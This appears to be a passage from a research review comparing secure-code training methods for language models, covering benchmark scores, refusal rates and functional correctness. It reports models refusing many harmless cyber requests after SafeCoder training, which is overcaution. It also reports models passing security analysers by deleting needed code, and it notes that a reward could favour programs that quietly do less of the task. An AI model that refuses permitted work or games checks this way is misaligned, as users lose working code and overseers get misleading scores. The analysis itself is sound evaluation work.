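| Working and secure code, CWEval | 48.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% |
| Attack requests without harmful help | 99.1% | 99.1% | 96.2% | 99.5% | 82.5% |
| Harmless cyber requests answered | 90.1% | 93.9% | 97.9% | 26.3% | 94.3% |
| Solved problems, HumanEval+ | 79.9% | 81.1% | 82.4% | 48.8% | 82.3% |

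The original model already avoided giving harmful help with 99.1% of attack requests, but it wrote secure code less than half the time on CodeLMSec. Rule learning raised the CodeLMSec score by 15 points and did not change the attack result. Code security can evidently improve a great deal without any change in attack compliance, at least in a model that already complies with almost no attack requests.

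The finished 32-billion-parameter model fits the same pattern. It avoided giving harmful help in 99.2% of attack tests, about the same as Claude Sonnet 4 (99.7%) and OpenAI's o4-mini (99.6%). On CyberSecEval, however, 80.8% of its code was secure, compared with 67.9% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 64.5% for o4-mini. The models differ in many other ways, but their nearly identical attack results are a poor guide to how secure their code is.

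PurpCode's rule-learning stage used 12,000 secure-coding prompts and 8,000 malicious requests, and its reinforcement stage used 78,000 secure-coding prompts and 8,000 malicious requests. The controlled comparisons include no model trained on the malicious requests alone, so they don't isolate the effect of refusal training.

Some of the secure-coding prompts request an insecure method by name, and others ask the model to add vulnerabilities to existing code. In one example from Liu and colleagues, the user asks for a program that sends email and ignores security measures, and the model refuses. Removing the separate set of malicious requests would therefore still leave some refusal training in the data.

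ProSec is a better test of whether security training affects refusals, because it aims only at code. After ProSec training, the model gave harmful help on 17.5% of attack requests, up from 0.9%. Training on examples that always answer with code may weaken the model's tendency to refuse. But ProSec training made little difference on a second set of malicious prompts, which other university teams had written to attack an earlier PurpCode model. The full PurpCode training also raised compliance with attack requests, from 0.9% to 3.8%. Liu and colleagues attribute this increase to randomness, which is plausible because a similar run with a different sampling method stayed at 0.8%.

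SafeCoder seems to have the opposite effect, since the model trained with it answered only 26.3% of harmless cyber requests. Liu and colleagues treat this as excessive refusal, but their judge also counts irrelevant and unsafe answers as failures. The model's HumanEval+ score also fell by 31 points, so general damage to the model may explain much of the result. Liu and colleagues applied SafeCoder to a model that was already instruction-tuned, although He and colleagues had said it was not designed for such models.

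PurpCode also gives some evidence that secure coding can generalise. Its security training concentrated on Python, but security on CyberSecEval improved in every other language tested, including C, Java and Rust. Generalising to a new language is easier than generalising to a new kind of weakness, because database queries built from strings look much the same in every language.

### Whether the secure programs still work

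Nearly all of these security gains were measured with analysers that can rate a program secure because it does too little. With SafeCoder, 97.9% of the 14-billion-parameter model's code was rated secure on CodeLMSec, which uses CodeQL, but the model's score fell from 48% to 20% on CWEval, which also requires the code to work.

PurpCode and ProSec did better, but their gains on CWEval were small. All the scores in that row are multiples of 4%, which suggests a test of 25 tasks. If so, PurpCode gained one task and ProSec gained two. Their HumanEval+ scores also rose slightly, so the training had not damaged the model's general coding ability. Given the small CWEval gains, the large improvements on CodeLMSec may not mean that users receive many more programs that are both working and secure.

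*Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2026) tests the same objection on a larger scale, comparing four older techniques on two collections of more than 1,000 Python tasks each. SafeCoder and its predecessor SVEN, which uses similar pairs of programs, change the model's training. CodeGuard+ steers the choice of tokens while the model writes, and PromSec repeatedly rewrites the prompt. A program counted as functional and secure only if it passed all its functional tests and none of three analysers found a flaw.

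Most of the techniques made models write working code less often. On SecCodePLT+, a version of the SecCodePLT benchmark with added functional tests, SVEN and SafeCoder each cut CodeLlama's functional score by more than half. Almost no combination of technique and model raised the share of code on this benchmark that was both functional and secure. However, even GPT-4o solved only 8.7% of these tasks, so they leave little room to measure an improvement.

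The security gains were also smaller under other analysers. On BigCodeBench, the other collection, about 65% of Qwen2.5-Coder's programs passed Bearer and about 75% passed Bandit, both before and after SafeCoder was added. The flaw Bearer found most often in the SafeCoder programs was weak cryptography. SafeCoder's training data includes that weakness, so unfamiliar flaws alone don't explain why the score didn't improve.

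Dai and colleagues then read programs that had worked before a technique and afterwards passed the security checks but no longer worked. They did this for one model, DeepSeek-Coder, on BigCodeBench. Deleting the risky code was the most common cause for every technique:

| Technique | Programs examined | Risky code deleted |
|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 69 | 52 |
| SafeCoder | 20 | 12 |
| CodeGuard+ | 31 | 21 |
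| PromSec | 63 | 58 |

In six of the SVEN cases, the model produced nonsense, such as the same word over and over. Five of the 20 SafeCoder programs still had a vulnerability that all three analysers missed.

This is a serious objection to SafeCoder's original results, but it doesn't show that security examples caused all the damage. The SafeCoder paper compared models given the same ordinary tuning, with and without security examples. Dai and colleagues compared each treated model with the untreated one, so additional fine-tuning of any kind could account for some of the damage. The two studies also used different tests, and a model could keep its HumanEval score while getting worse at the file handling and system commands that security training affects most.

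Preference training can improve qualities of code other than security, but those gains are not evidence about security. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, a master's thesis at York University, Sivapiran (2026) trained five open models and their instruction-tuned versions on two kinds of preference pairs. Pairs about working code improved results by an average of 4.9%, though unreliably. Pairs about other qualities improved them by 10.6%, more consistently. Those qualities were instruction following, readability, efficiency, style and explanation, and did not include security.

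Sivapiran left the model unchanged and optimised its prompt for security instead. This raised security scores by 20–33% when the model had ten attempts at each task. Counting a task as solved if any of the ten programs succeeds favours the method, because a user may have no way of knowing which program to choose. The method also uses the improved prompt only on tasks that failed the first time, so some of the gain could come from trying again.

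Reinforcement learning could address the problem of broken code, but PurpCode's reward only partly does so. It checks functional correctness on ordinary programming prompts and security on secure-coding prompts. A short harmless program that ignores a secure-coding task would still earn the full reward, because it contains code and passes CodeGuru. The ordinary prompts discourage such programs in general, but a model could still learn to write programs that do less of the task when a request looks risky.

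Patir and colleagues recommend training with feedback from running the code, with functional tests and attacks applied to the same program. A model would then get no reward for deleting dangerous lines that the program needed, or for refusing an ordinary request. Developers would therefore have to use separate prompts to teach models to refuse malicious requests, and could measure separately how that training affects code.
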